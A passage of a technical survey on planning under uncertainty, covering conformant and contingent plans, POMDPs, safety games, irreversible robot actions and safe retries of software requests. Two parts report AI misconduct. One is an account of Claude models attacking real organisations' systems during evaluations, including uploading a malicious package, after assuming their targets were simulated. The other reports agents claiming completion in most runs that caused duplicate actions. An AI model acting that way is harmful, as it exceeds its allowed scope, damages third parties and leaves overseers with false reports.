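One of these problems involves collecting coins and has about $10^{16}$ starting states. In 2009, T0 and Conformant-FF both failed to solve it within two hours. Fang and colleagues' planner solved it in 24 seconds, using 84 starting states to build a plan of 1,009 actions. But their planner solved none of the 21 problems in a family where the robot can pick up an object only with an empty hand, while DNF solved all of them.

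### Starting states read from a camera image

All these methods assume that someone has listed the possible starting states. A household robot has to produce the list itself from what its camera shows. The system that Azran and colleagues tested in simulated homes uses a vision-language model to produce the list, then passes it to an existing conformant planner.

The system asks the vision-language model a separate question about each fact, such as whether the cabinet is open. The possible answers are "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't show enough to tell. The system uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these three words, rather than the text of its answer. If "null" is the most likely, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the system sets the fact's probability by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false".

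When the robot looks again, the system multiplies the odds from the new image by the odds it already had. If two images each give a fact a probability of 0.7, the combined odds are $\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9}$, or a probability of about 0.84. An image that gives 0.5 changes nothing. This rule treats each image as independent evidence, so if the vision-language model makes the same mistake in every image, the system becomes more confident in that mistake each time.

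The system next turns the probabilities of single facts into a belief distribution by multiplying them as if the facts were independent and ruling out impossible combinations, such as one object in two places. It then lists states from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. To avoid going through every combination, it starts with the most likely value of each fact and changes one fact at a time. The conformant planner then finds a plan that works from every state on the list.

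In one task the robot had to put a book on a shelf. A radio behind the gripper made it look as if the robot was already holding the book. A planner that relied on this reading would have sent the robot to the shelf with an empty gripper. The list included both possibilities, so the plan worked in either case.

Azran and colleagues compared their system with two simpler ones that used the same vision-language model. In one, the model wrote the plan itself. In the other, the model chose a single most likely state, and an ordinary planner made a plan from that state.

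| | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, model writes the plan | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Completed, single most likely state | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Completed, list of likely states | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, single most likely state | 40.0% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| First plan valid, list of likely states | 66.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The system with a list completed far more tasks at every difficulty level, but its first plans were better only on simple tasks. On medium and hard tasks, they were valid exactly as often as plans based on a single state, so most of the advantage there must come from looking again and replanning. The system with a list also called its planner about twice per task on average, compared with four to ten times for the single-state system.

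A vision-language model's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, so replanning after every unexpected answer would never end. An execution monitor therefore triggers replanning in only three situations.

- **The plan has become improbable.** After each action, the monitor works out the current probability of the states that the plan was made for. If it falls below the threshold, the system makes a new list and a new plan.
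- **The next action looks unsafe.** Before each action, the monitor checks it against the set of possible states. This is meant for cases where the vision-language model was confident from a distance but becomes less sure as the robot gets closer.
- **The plan has run out.** If the robot has finished the plan and the goal is still not probable enough, the system plans again.

The robot stops when the probability of the goal reaches the threshold, so it can stop too early if the vision-language model is wrong about the result.

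### What the guarantee covers when unlikely states are left out

A plan for a shortened list is guaranteed to work only from the states on the list. The planner also checks preconditions only in those states, so if the true state is not on the list, the robot may attempt an action that is not allowed. Since the monitor can replace the plan at any time, the robot's actions are not fixed in advance either.

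If the threshold is 0.9, the listed states have a total probability of at least 0.9, and the plan works from all of them, so it succeeds with at least that probability if the system's probabilities are correct. Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, in *A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning*, take the starting probabilities as given and solve exactly the problem of finding a plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. A robot's probabilities come from a vision-language model and may be wrong. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026), a follow-up to the household study, therefore distinguishes the probability that the system assigns to its list from how often the list contains the true state. The two agree only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that states given a probability of 70% are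 the true ones about 70% of the time. Treating the facts as independent is another source of error, because glare or an obstruction can affect several answers at once.

Azran and colleagues prove that the list contains the true state if the errors summed over all the facts stay below the threshold, but this condition is hard to meet in a cluttered room. With 50 facts and a threshold of 0.9, the average error has to be below 0.018. A fact that the camera cannot see has a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5 whether it is true or false. Two such facts bring the sum to 1, which no threshold exceeds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true state is on the list, though it may be. Azran and colleagues also prove that the robot will have a valid plan after finitely many looks at an unchanging scene, provided that every fact is visible some of the time and that the vision-language model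 favours the right answer by some minimum margin whenever it gives an answer.

Azran and Keren's example shows how much depends on the threshold. A robot has to put milk on one of two fridge shelves. The vision-language model gives a probability of 60% that the top shelf is clear and 95% that the bottom one is. If the two are independent, there are four possible states.

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability | Running total |
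|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| blocked | clear | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| clear | blocked | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| blocked | blocked | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A system that plans for only the most likely state may choose the top shelf, which carries a 40% chance of hitting something. With a threshold of 0.9, the list contains the first two states. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so putting the milk there is a conformant plan for the list. With a threshold of 0.96, the list also includes the third state, and neither shelf is clear in all three. Unless the robot can clear a shelf first, it has no guaranteed plan. Azran and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when the planner finds no plan. Lowering it to 0.9 makes the plan possible again, but the bottom shelf still has a 5% chance of being blocked.

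## Two doors and a tiger: when no fixed plan is safe

In the fridge example, the robot had no guaranteed plan once its list included one state with the top shelf blocked and another with the bottom shelf blocked. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a smaller problem of this kind that has become a standard example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

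In the original version, the agent gains 10 points for the reward, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the agent plays again. It is easier to see what an agent can guarantee in a version where the tiger kills the agent and the goal is to reach the reward alive.

### Why no fixed plan works

Suppose first that the agent hears nothing. Its belief state contains two states, tiger left and tiger right, and waiting rules out neither. Whichever door a fixed sequence opens first, the tiger is behind it in one of the two states, and the agent dies if it started in that state. A sequence that opens no door never reaches the reward. No conformant plan therefore exists, although the agent would need only one action if it knew where the tiger was.

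If the wrong door led to an empty room, "open left, open right" would be a conformant plan, like the robot hand's plan to try both places in turn. Trying every possibility works as long as the agent can try again after a wrong attempt. Here it can't, because opening the wrong door kills the agent and no action can undo that.

A guaranteed plan can exist even when some actions could cause irreversible harm. Suppose the agent could push drugged meat under a door without affecting a reward behind it. It could push meat under the left door, then the right, and then open the left door, then the right. This would put the tiger to sleep wherever it was, just as sterilising an instrument works whether or not it was already sterile. Without the meat, the fatal version has no guaranteed plan because each door is deadly to open in one of the two states, and no earlier action makes it safe in both.

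### What listening adds

With perfect hearing, the agent has a contingent plan. It listens once and opens the door on the silent side. The plan has one branch and works from both starting states.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent imperfect hearing. The sound seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears it on the same side $n$ times in a row, the probability that the tiger is on that side is

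$$\frac{0.85^n}{0.85^n + 0.15^n}.$$

| Agreeing sounds | Probability that they are right | Risk in opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.970 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.999999 | less than one in a million |

A sound from the opposite side cancels one of these, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

The probability never reaches 1, because any series of sounds can occur with the tiger on either side. A plan that opens a door after some series of sounds may therefore open the door with the tiger behind it. Rintanen concludes in *Conditional Planning in the Discrete Belief Space* that, for plans that must succeed with certainty, an observation with any chance of being wrong is no more useful than no observation. This applies when the error can go in either direction, as it can here. An observation that is sometimes missing but never wrong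 can still establish where the tiger is.

An agent can be certain of avoiding the tiger only if it never opens a door. If it just waits and listens, it is guaranteed to stay alive, but it never gets the reward.

The risks in the table, like the household robot's rule for combining images, assume that each error is independent of the others. If an echo swapped left and right in one building in a hundred, the agent's risk would never fall below 1%, however long it listened.

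### Acting on probabilities

The version with points is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations and three functions:

- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

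The agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. It keeps a belief distribution $b$, which gives the probability of each state. (Papers on POMDPs usually call this a belief state too.) After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new distribution is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so after one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is $0.85 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.85$.

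The belief distribution contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state, so a policy can choose each action from the distribution alone. There are infinitely many distributions, but Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for the tiger problem only needs to track how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The agent listens until the difference is two, then opens the door on the side where it has heard the tiger less often. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, it waits for a difference of five.

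When listening is 85% accurate, 3.0% of this policy's openings are of the tiger's door. Each opening earns 6.7 points on average and the listening before it loses about 2.7, so the agent gains about 4 points overall. Over 23 openings, it will more likely than not meet the tiger at least once. The policy is the best one for the score, but an agent that follows it for long enough is almost certain to meet the tiger, because the penalty subtracts points for that outcome without forbidding it.

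### Certain, probability-one and threshold guarantees

A plan has a certain guarantee if every possible execution reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps. A probability-one guarantee also allows executions that never reach the goal, provided that their total probability is zero. A threshold guarantee requires only that the plan succeeds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. The agent's hearing determines which of these it can have in the fatal version:

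| What the agent hears | Strongest guarantee of reaching the reward alive |
|---|---|
| always the correct side | certain, after listening once |
| sometimes nothing, but never the wrong side | probability one |
| the wrong side 15% of the time | any threshold below 1 |
| nothing | 50% |

For the second row, suppose the tiger growls half the times the agent listens. The agent listens until it hears a growl, then opens the other door. It never meets the tiger, and the chance that it is still waiting after listening ten times is 1 in 1,024. But no number of attempts guarantees a growl. Rintanen accepts such looping plans as solutions if the agent can still reach the goal from every state they may lead to.

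For a fixed sequence of finite length, being certain to succeed is the same as succeeding with probability 1. There are finitely many combinations of starting state and outcomes, each with a positive probability, so if one fails, the probability of success is below 1.

### Why 99% can be harder than certainty

Whether a plan with a certain or probability-one guarantee exists depends only on which outcomes are possible, and their exact probabilities make no difference. A planner can therefore work with sets of states, and a finite problem has only finitely many of these. The question always has a computable answer, though the computation can be enormous. Rintanen proved the last line of this table, which completes the picture for problems described by facts and actions:

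| What the agent knows | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| the starting state and every action's exact effect | PSPACE-complete |
| the current state at every step, but not the outcomes of its actions in advance | EXP-complete |
| nothing beyond the list of starting states | EXPSPACE-complete |
| part of the current state | 2-EXP-complete |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the description. For 2-EXP, the exponent may itself be exponential. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

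Under partial observability, the planner has to reason about sets of states, as it does when the agent sees nothing, and also branch on observations, as it does when the agent sees everything. Rintanen's proof extends the earlier construction, which used a Turing machine and a watched cell, by letting the planner choose some of the machine's moves and the environment choose others. The agent observes the environment's choices and branches on them. A machine of this kind with exponential memory can solve every problem in 2-EXP.

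Threshold guarantees are harder still to check. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. This is true even without observations, when every plan is a fixed sequence, and Rintanen notes that it is true for any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Given enough time and memory, a computer can always determine whether some fixed plan is certain to succeed, but no method can always determine whether one succeeds with a probability of at least 99%.

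The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are finite machines where each input leads to the next state with given probabilities. Haddad, in *Probabilistic Aspects of Computer Science*, introduces them with a traveller who must book transport, a place to stay and exhibition tickets, in that order, before the holiday starts. One series of bookings succeeds with probability 27/64. The machine's inputs correspond to actions, its words (sequences of inputs) to fixed plans, and its accepting states to goal states. A method for deciding whether a good enough plan exists could therefore also be used to decide whether a machine accepts some word with a high enough probability. Mathematicians already knew that no method can do this for every machine.

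The reason is that these machines can encode a puzzle known as the Post correspondence problem. Each kind of tile in the puzzle has one string of digits on top and another on the bottom. The task is to find a row of tiles, with repeats allowed, that has the same string along the top as along the bottom. If tile A has 12 over 1 and tile B has 1 over 21, placing A before B gives 121 along both the top and the bottom. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a row exists.

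One way to turn the puzzle into a planning problem is to write the strings with only the digits 1 and 2 and have each action add one tile.

1. A hidden marker starts as "undecided". If the new tile's top string has $m$ digits, the marker stays undecided with probability $3^{-m}$. It changes to "yes" with a probability equal to the fraction that has those digits after the point in base 3, and otherwise to "no". Once it is "yes" or "no", it never changes. For tile A, these three probabilities are 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9. After a whole row of tiles, the probability of "yes" is exactly the fraction $x$ whose digits are the entire top string.
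2. A second marker does the same for the bottom string, which gives a fraction $y$. A hidden coin toss determines which marker counts. The top marker passes if it is "yes", and the bottom one passes if it is not "yes". The probability of a pass is $p = (x + 1 - y)/2$, which equals 1/2 exactly when the two strings match.
3. The planning problem contains two independent copies of this arrangement, and the goal is for the first to pass and the second to fail. The probability of reaching the goal is $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when $p = 1/2$ and smaller otherwise.

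A plan with at least one action therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/4 exactly when its row of tiles solves the puzzle. A computer that tries longer and longer plans will find a solution if there is one. If there is none, it may search forever, because no general rule gives a length at which it can safely stop.

In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote shows that the question is undecidable even for a single machine with seven states and five inputs, where only the starting probabilities vary. These results rule out a method that works for every problem, but some problems, such as the tiger problem, are easy. According to the abstract of the later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the results apply when the agent has only probabilistic information about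 the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. A planner that considers only plans of up to 100 actions can in principle check them all.

### Plans with only a few branches

A contingent plan can have far more branches than anyone can review. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, look for the best plan with at most $k$ branch points. With $k = 0$, the problem is conformant planning with probabilities, and with no limit on $k$, it is finding the best policy. They were motivated by the daily plans for a Mars rover, which scientists and mission staff have to understand and edit. Engineers also have limited time to simulate these plans in detail, and the link to the rover has limited capacity.

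Their method creates a copy of the planning problem for each number of branches remaining. In every copy, ordinary actions give the agent no information. A special "observe and branch" action takes no time, gives the agent one observation, and moves it to the copy with one branch fewer. When no branches remain, the agent is in the conformant version of the problem and must finish with a fixed sequence of actions. The planner solves that version first, then the copy with one branch, then two, and so on, so its results also show how much each extra branch would improve the plan.

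Suppose the agent plays the points version of the tiger problem once, can walk away for zero points, and branches after each sound. If it can branch only once, listening and then opening a door loses 7.5 points on average, so it should walk away instead. With two branch points on each path, it can listen twice and open a door only if the sounds agree, which earns 3.0 points on average. With no limit, the best plan is to listen until it has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, which earns 5.2 points on average. In the fatal version with perfect hearing, one branch is enough to guarantee safety.

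Limiting a plan's branches makes it easier to read but can make it harder to find. Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, proved that for an agent that can see the whole state, deciding whether a plan with at most $k$ branch points exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This is as hard as conformant planning, while the same problem without a limit on branches is only EXP-complete. With unlimited branching, the agent can look at the state after every action, so the planner never has to consider several possible states at once, as it does between branch points when their number is limited.

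An agent can also fix its actions in advance and still use what it observes. Bonet's example is the game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of colours and learns after each guess how many are right. Normally each guess depends on the earlier answers. With three positions and three colours, however, the answers to three fixed guesses are enough to identify any code, so the player doesn't need them until the end. Bonet calls this a conformant plan too, although it relies on observations to reach the goal of knowing the code.

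### Staying safe without learning the answer

Sometimes an agent needs to learn only enough to find an action that works in all the states that are still possible. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) gives an example that also has two doors. A robot moves towards a wall at a constant speed and has to pass through one of two openings, at heights between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. It starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can move up or down by at most 1 at each step. It passes a beacon once. The beacon reports the robot's height with a constant error of either +1 or −1, and the robot never finds out which.

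No fixed sequence works here. Each move shifts all the possible heights by the same amount, so they still cover a range of 6 when the robot reaches the wall, and each opening is only 1 high. With the beacon, the robot can update the reported height as it moves and steer until it is 1.5. Its true height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and both line up with an opening. The robot has six moves left after the beacon, enough for any possible reading. Unlike the agent at the tiger's doors, the robot has an action that is right in both cases.

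Problems like this are called safety games. The agent has to stay out of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. Pan and colleagues' program, Verena, looks for a strategy in two phases. It first examines short safe runs to work out what the agent has to remember, which in the example is the adjusted beacon reading. It then searches for rules that choose an action from this memory and update it after each observation. The strategy comes with a proof that

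- the initial memory covers every possible starting state,
- every state that fits the current memory is safe, and
- after each action and observation, the updated memory covers every state that may result.

The researchers tested Verena on 30 problems in which drones, robots, landing craft and network software act on incomplete information. It solved 29 of them, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Verena can find a safe strategy or prove that none exists, and 20 of the 30 problems have one. On a larger set of 45 problems, Verena solved 44, while a version that remembered only the last three observations solved 27. Verena may run forever on some problems, because no algorithm can solve every safety game with infinitely many states.

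A strategy can win a safety game without achieving anything. In the tiger problem, an agent wins the safety game if it never opens a door. The robot's game is more demanding because the robot cannot stop before it reaches the wall.

### Checking only before irreversible actions

Sensing takes time, so checking every assumption may not be worthwhile. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* describes a control system for a robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. The system classifies an action as irreversible if the robot's reversible actions cannot undo it. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from a powered unit, which damages the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. The robot may take a reversible action on an unverified assumption, since a mistake only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition,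 using the least demanding set of measurements that will settle them.

If the measurements are correct, the rule prevents every irreversible action with a false precondition, even if the planner is unreliable or the inventory records are wrong. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the robot took no such action. Under an optimistic rule that allowed any action not known to be illegal, the robot took such an action in about 7% of trials. In 58 more detailed simulations, a language model wrote the plans. While working normally, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unverified precondition 19 times, and the system blocked all 19.

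Checking selectively also saved time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot had to verify the preconditions of every action.

The guarantee fails if measurements can be wrong, because the system treats each conclusive measurement as true. An agent that handled the tiger's sounds this way would open a door after the first sound and die 15% of the time. The lunar robot's sensors were far more accurate. In the detailed simulations, 0.72% of the values they reported were wrong. The researchers raised the error rate in separate trials and saw no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%.

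Sometimes no measurement can establish in time whether an action's precondition holds. Removing a module from a powered unit requires approval from Earth, but the request may be refused, or Earth may drop below the horizon before a reply is sent. In either case, the robot stops and reports which action it could not take. In 28,000 trials of a repair that needed this approval, the robot completed the repair in 14,022 and stopped safely after a refusal in 13,965.

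## Repeating a software request whose outcome is unknown

An agent that works through software often faces a planning problem with only two possible states. For example, it may send a request to a payment service and get no reply within the time limit. The agent sees the same timeout whether the network lost the request before it reached the service or lost the reply after the service carried it out.

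Suppose an agent sends the request "add a payment of 50" and doesn't know whether it worked. If the agent sends it again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, it may not pay at all. Now suppose someone has entered payment 17 as 30 by mistake, and the request was "set payment 17 to 50". The agent can repeat this request, because it sets the payment to 50 whether or not the first one worked.

| | If the first request was lost | If it took effect |
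|---|---|---|
| "Add a payment of 50", after the timeout | no payment | one payment |
| after sending it again | one payment | two payments |
| "Set payment 17 to 50", after the timeout | 30 | 50 |
| after sending it again | 50 | 50 |

Sending the "set" request again is a one-step conformant plan. An agent that can only add money to a balance and take it back has no conformant plan. These actions are reversible, like the lamp's toggle button, and they leave the two possible balances 50 apart.

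### Requests that are safe to repeat

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for the protocol that browsers and most web services use, calls a type of request idempotent if sending it several times has the same intended effect on the server as sending it once. PUT, which replaces the contents of an address, and DELETE are idempotent, but POST, which services often use to add a new record, is not. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, a program may repeat a PUT automatically. It should not automatically repeat a POST unless that particular request is known to be safe to repeat, or the program can detect that the first one never took effect.

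Write $f(s)$ for the state that a request produces from state $s$. The request is idempotent if $f(f(s)) = f(s)$ for every $s$. After a timeout, the belief state is $\{s, f(s)\}$. Sending the request again gives

$$\{f(s),\, f(f(s))\} = \{f(s)\},$$

so "not done" and "done" merge into "done". An idempotent request doesn't have to merge any other states. Deleting file A removes the uncertainty about file A, but an agent that was unsure about file B remains unsure. Any idempotent request that changes something is also irreversible, because it leads to the same state from $s$ and from $f(s)$. "Set payment 17 to 50" erases the old value, and nobody can recover the 30 from the result.

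The server's replies may still differ. MDN, a reference site for web developers, notes that the first DELETE will probably return a success code and later ones "not found". This doesn't affect a fixed plan, which ignores the replies, but an agent that reads them could mistake "not found" for a sign that the deletion failed.

The one-step plan is guaranteed to work only if the model assumes that the second request arrives. If the network can lose the second request too, no fixed number of attempts is certain to succeed, as with the vacuum cleaner whose moves sometimes fail. Programs therefore repeat the request until they receive a reply. This contingent plan reaches the goal with probability one if each attempt has some minimum chance of getting through.

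### When a repeat does damage

The network may also delay the first request instead of losing it. In this example, the customer later asks for a change to 80.

| Event | Payment 17 |
|---|---|
| The agent sends "set to 50", which the network delays | 30 |
| After a timeout, the agent sends "set to 50" again | 50 |
| The agent sends "set to 80" | 80 |
| The delayed first request arrives | 50 |

The payment is wrong even though each request was idempotent, because the definition covers identical requests sent one after another, and here a different request came between them.

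A second user can cause the same kind of error. Suppose the first request took effect, and a colleague then corrected the payment to 70. When the agent repeats its request, it overwrites the correction. Fielding warns that others may act on the same data in parallel, so a successful reply shows only that the change was in place when the server processed the request. The agent can prevent this overwrite with a conditional request, which asks the server to set the payment to 50 only if it is still at version 3, the version the agent last saw. If the first request or the colleague has already changed the payment, its version number is higher and the server rejects the repeat. The server would reject the delayed request in the table for the same reason. But if the network lost the first request and the colleague then entered 70, the payment stays at 70. The condition guarantees that the agent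 overwrites nobody's change, but not that the payment ends at 50.

A repeat can also have side effects. If the service emails a receipt after every update, the payment ends at 50 but the customer may receive two receipts. Idempotence covers only what the user asked for, so the standard lets a server do other things each time a request arrives. If the planner's model included the number of emails sent, the request would not be idempotent in that model. As MDN points out, a server can also violate the standard by accepting a request under an idempotent method and acting on it anew each time.

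### Labelling a request so that the server recognises it

A service can make "add a payment of 50" safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the client creates and attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without adding another payment. Several payment services work this way. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) drafts a common format for the key.

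A key also handles delayed requests. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested language models on a case where the agent looks for the result of its request after a timeout and finds nothing. The first attempt may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have finished but not yet show up in the search. The table shows how many times the action eventually takes effect.

| What the agent does | First attempt failed | Still running | Finished but not yet visible |
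|---|---|---|---|
| repeats with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| repeats with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| does not repeat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row has the right result in every column. If the agent does nothing, it is guaranteed not to cause a duplicate, but the task may not get done.

The plan works only if the agent repeats the request with its original key. Liu and colleagues added a second, invalid key to the prompt and varied its description. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the request with the original key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the same key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Services also eventually delete old keys, after 24 hours in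 this test, and a repeat sent after that has no protection against duplication.

### Checking before repeating

If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can look for the result of its first request and repeat the request only if it finds none. Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't always work. Suppose, for simplicity, that results become visible at once, and that the agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when the network loses its request. It must then resend a lost request within those ten minutes. If the network instead delays the request by eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing until the request arrives as it would if the request were lost. It therefore resends the request, and both take effect. The same can happen however long the agent waits, if the delay is longer. Checking is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay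 and waits at least that long.

Li measured how often this happens by running nine language models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Faults occurred at chosen points, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. The table gives the results for the six strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once.

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
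|---|---|
| the service acted, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| the first request arrived late | 56% |
| the network delivered one request twice | 74% |

When the reply was lost, these models usually checked whether the action had been completed, found that it had, and didn't repeat it. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found no completed action. In the third case, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check, so only a key attached to the request in advance can help.

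In a separate experiment with four models, Li added a common type of software layer that automatically resends a failed request up to three times before the model sees any error. Overall, this blind repetition reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Gathering evidence helped when the evidence could show whether the request had taken effect, and most of the gain came from cases where the reply was lost.

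Unreliable evidence could be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of non-idempotent actions when they could look up the outcome, but only 13% when they could not. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

Waiting before checking helped only if the delay was short and known. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a layer that waited two minutes achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs, while one that waited one minute did so in 43%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a layer that waited an hour achieved exactly-once results in only 84% of runs.

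Changing the services made more difference. When all of them accepted keys, the models' overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the repeat. Idempotent actions also caused no duplicates, as the definition implies, but the duplicate rate would not include a repeat that overwrote someone else's change.

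A person reading the agents' reports would have missed most of the duplicates. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

### Acting only when every possible state allows it

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies belief-state reasoning to whole tasks. Its controller keeps a list of every state consistent with what the agent has seen. It rejects any action that would add a duplicate or another violation in any of those states, however improbable. It counts a task as complete only if the goal holds in all of them and no request still on its way could undo it.

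The researchers tested five methods on 37 simulated cases, which included linked billing records, half-finished batches and expired keys. One method stopped at once, one checked and waited before acting, one followed fixed rules based on what each service offered, one chose the best single next step, and a planner looked up to six steps ahead. The method that stopped at once had 2 safe, confirmed completions, and the other four had 28 each. Looking ahead therefore gained little here, and the planner took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the fixed rules.

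None of the five methods caused a new duplicate, but they all used the same safety check, so this result doesn't show which method is safest. The study also didn't test repeating requests blindly. The evidence against doing that comes from Li's experiment.

Zhu and colleagues then let two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, choose the actions under the same check. Given only the evidence, the models safely completed 9 of 58 runs, and the check blocked 317 unsafe proposals. When the models also saw the planner's recommended next action, they safely completed 30 runs, and the check blocked 123 unsafe proposals.

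The controller knew every possible starting state and every possible outcome of later attempts. Real services rarely publish that much information. Even with it, the four active methods left nine cases unresolved. In one, the request had taken effect but the service offered no way to look up the request, so the agent could not confirm that it had finished.

### A list of states that leaves out the real one

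All these methods depend on the first of the three conditions for a guarantee, a complete list of starting states. Four security incidents show how an agent's initial list can omit the true state. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

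In planning terms, the prompt listed only states in which every reachable system was simulated. Breaking into a machine is harmless in those states, but it was harmful in the models' actual state. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

These agents worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run and chose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, so they were not following fixed plans. The incidents are therefore relevant only to the assumption about starting states, not to how well conformant plans work.

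The false statement in the prompt does not fully explain what happened either. An agent without sensors could not have discovered the mistake, but these models saw considerable evidence that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the environment was real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

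At several points in the original run, Mythos 5 responded to such signs by reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A conformant planner also checks whether a step works in every possible state. But Mythos 5 considered only whether the step would advance the task, and ignored the harm it would do if the systems were real.

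## Language models planning in a building they cannot see

In those incidents, the models acted on a single guess about their surroundings, and it was wrong. Huang, Cao and colleagues studied the same behavior in simulated buildings, where a wrong guess leads only to a blocked move (*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, 2026).

The first setting is a coin hunt in a building with nine numbered rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. It can move in the four compass directions and take the coin. After each move, it receives a text description of its new surroundings. If it tries to go through a wall, it gets an error message and stays where it is. The coin is between two and six moves away in each of the 100 problems.

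The second setting has 100 household tasks, such as putting a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet. Each home has five rooms and fifteen pieces of furniture or containers, and the agent doesn't know how the rooms connect or where anything is. The researchers furnished the rooms realistically, so a model can use common sense to guess where the slippers are.

They tested three language models (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) with four methods, which combine two choices:

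- **How much to assume.** A conservative agent uses only facts it has been given or has observed. It plans as far as those facts reach, usually into an unexplored room, then looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact with a guess and plans all the way to the goal. It replans when the simulator rejects an action.
- **Who writes the plan.** The model either writes the list of actions itself or describes the problem in a formal planning language, and an ordinary planner then finds the actions.

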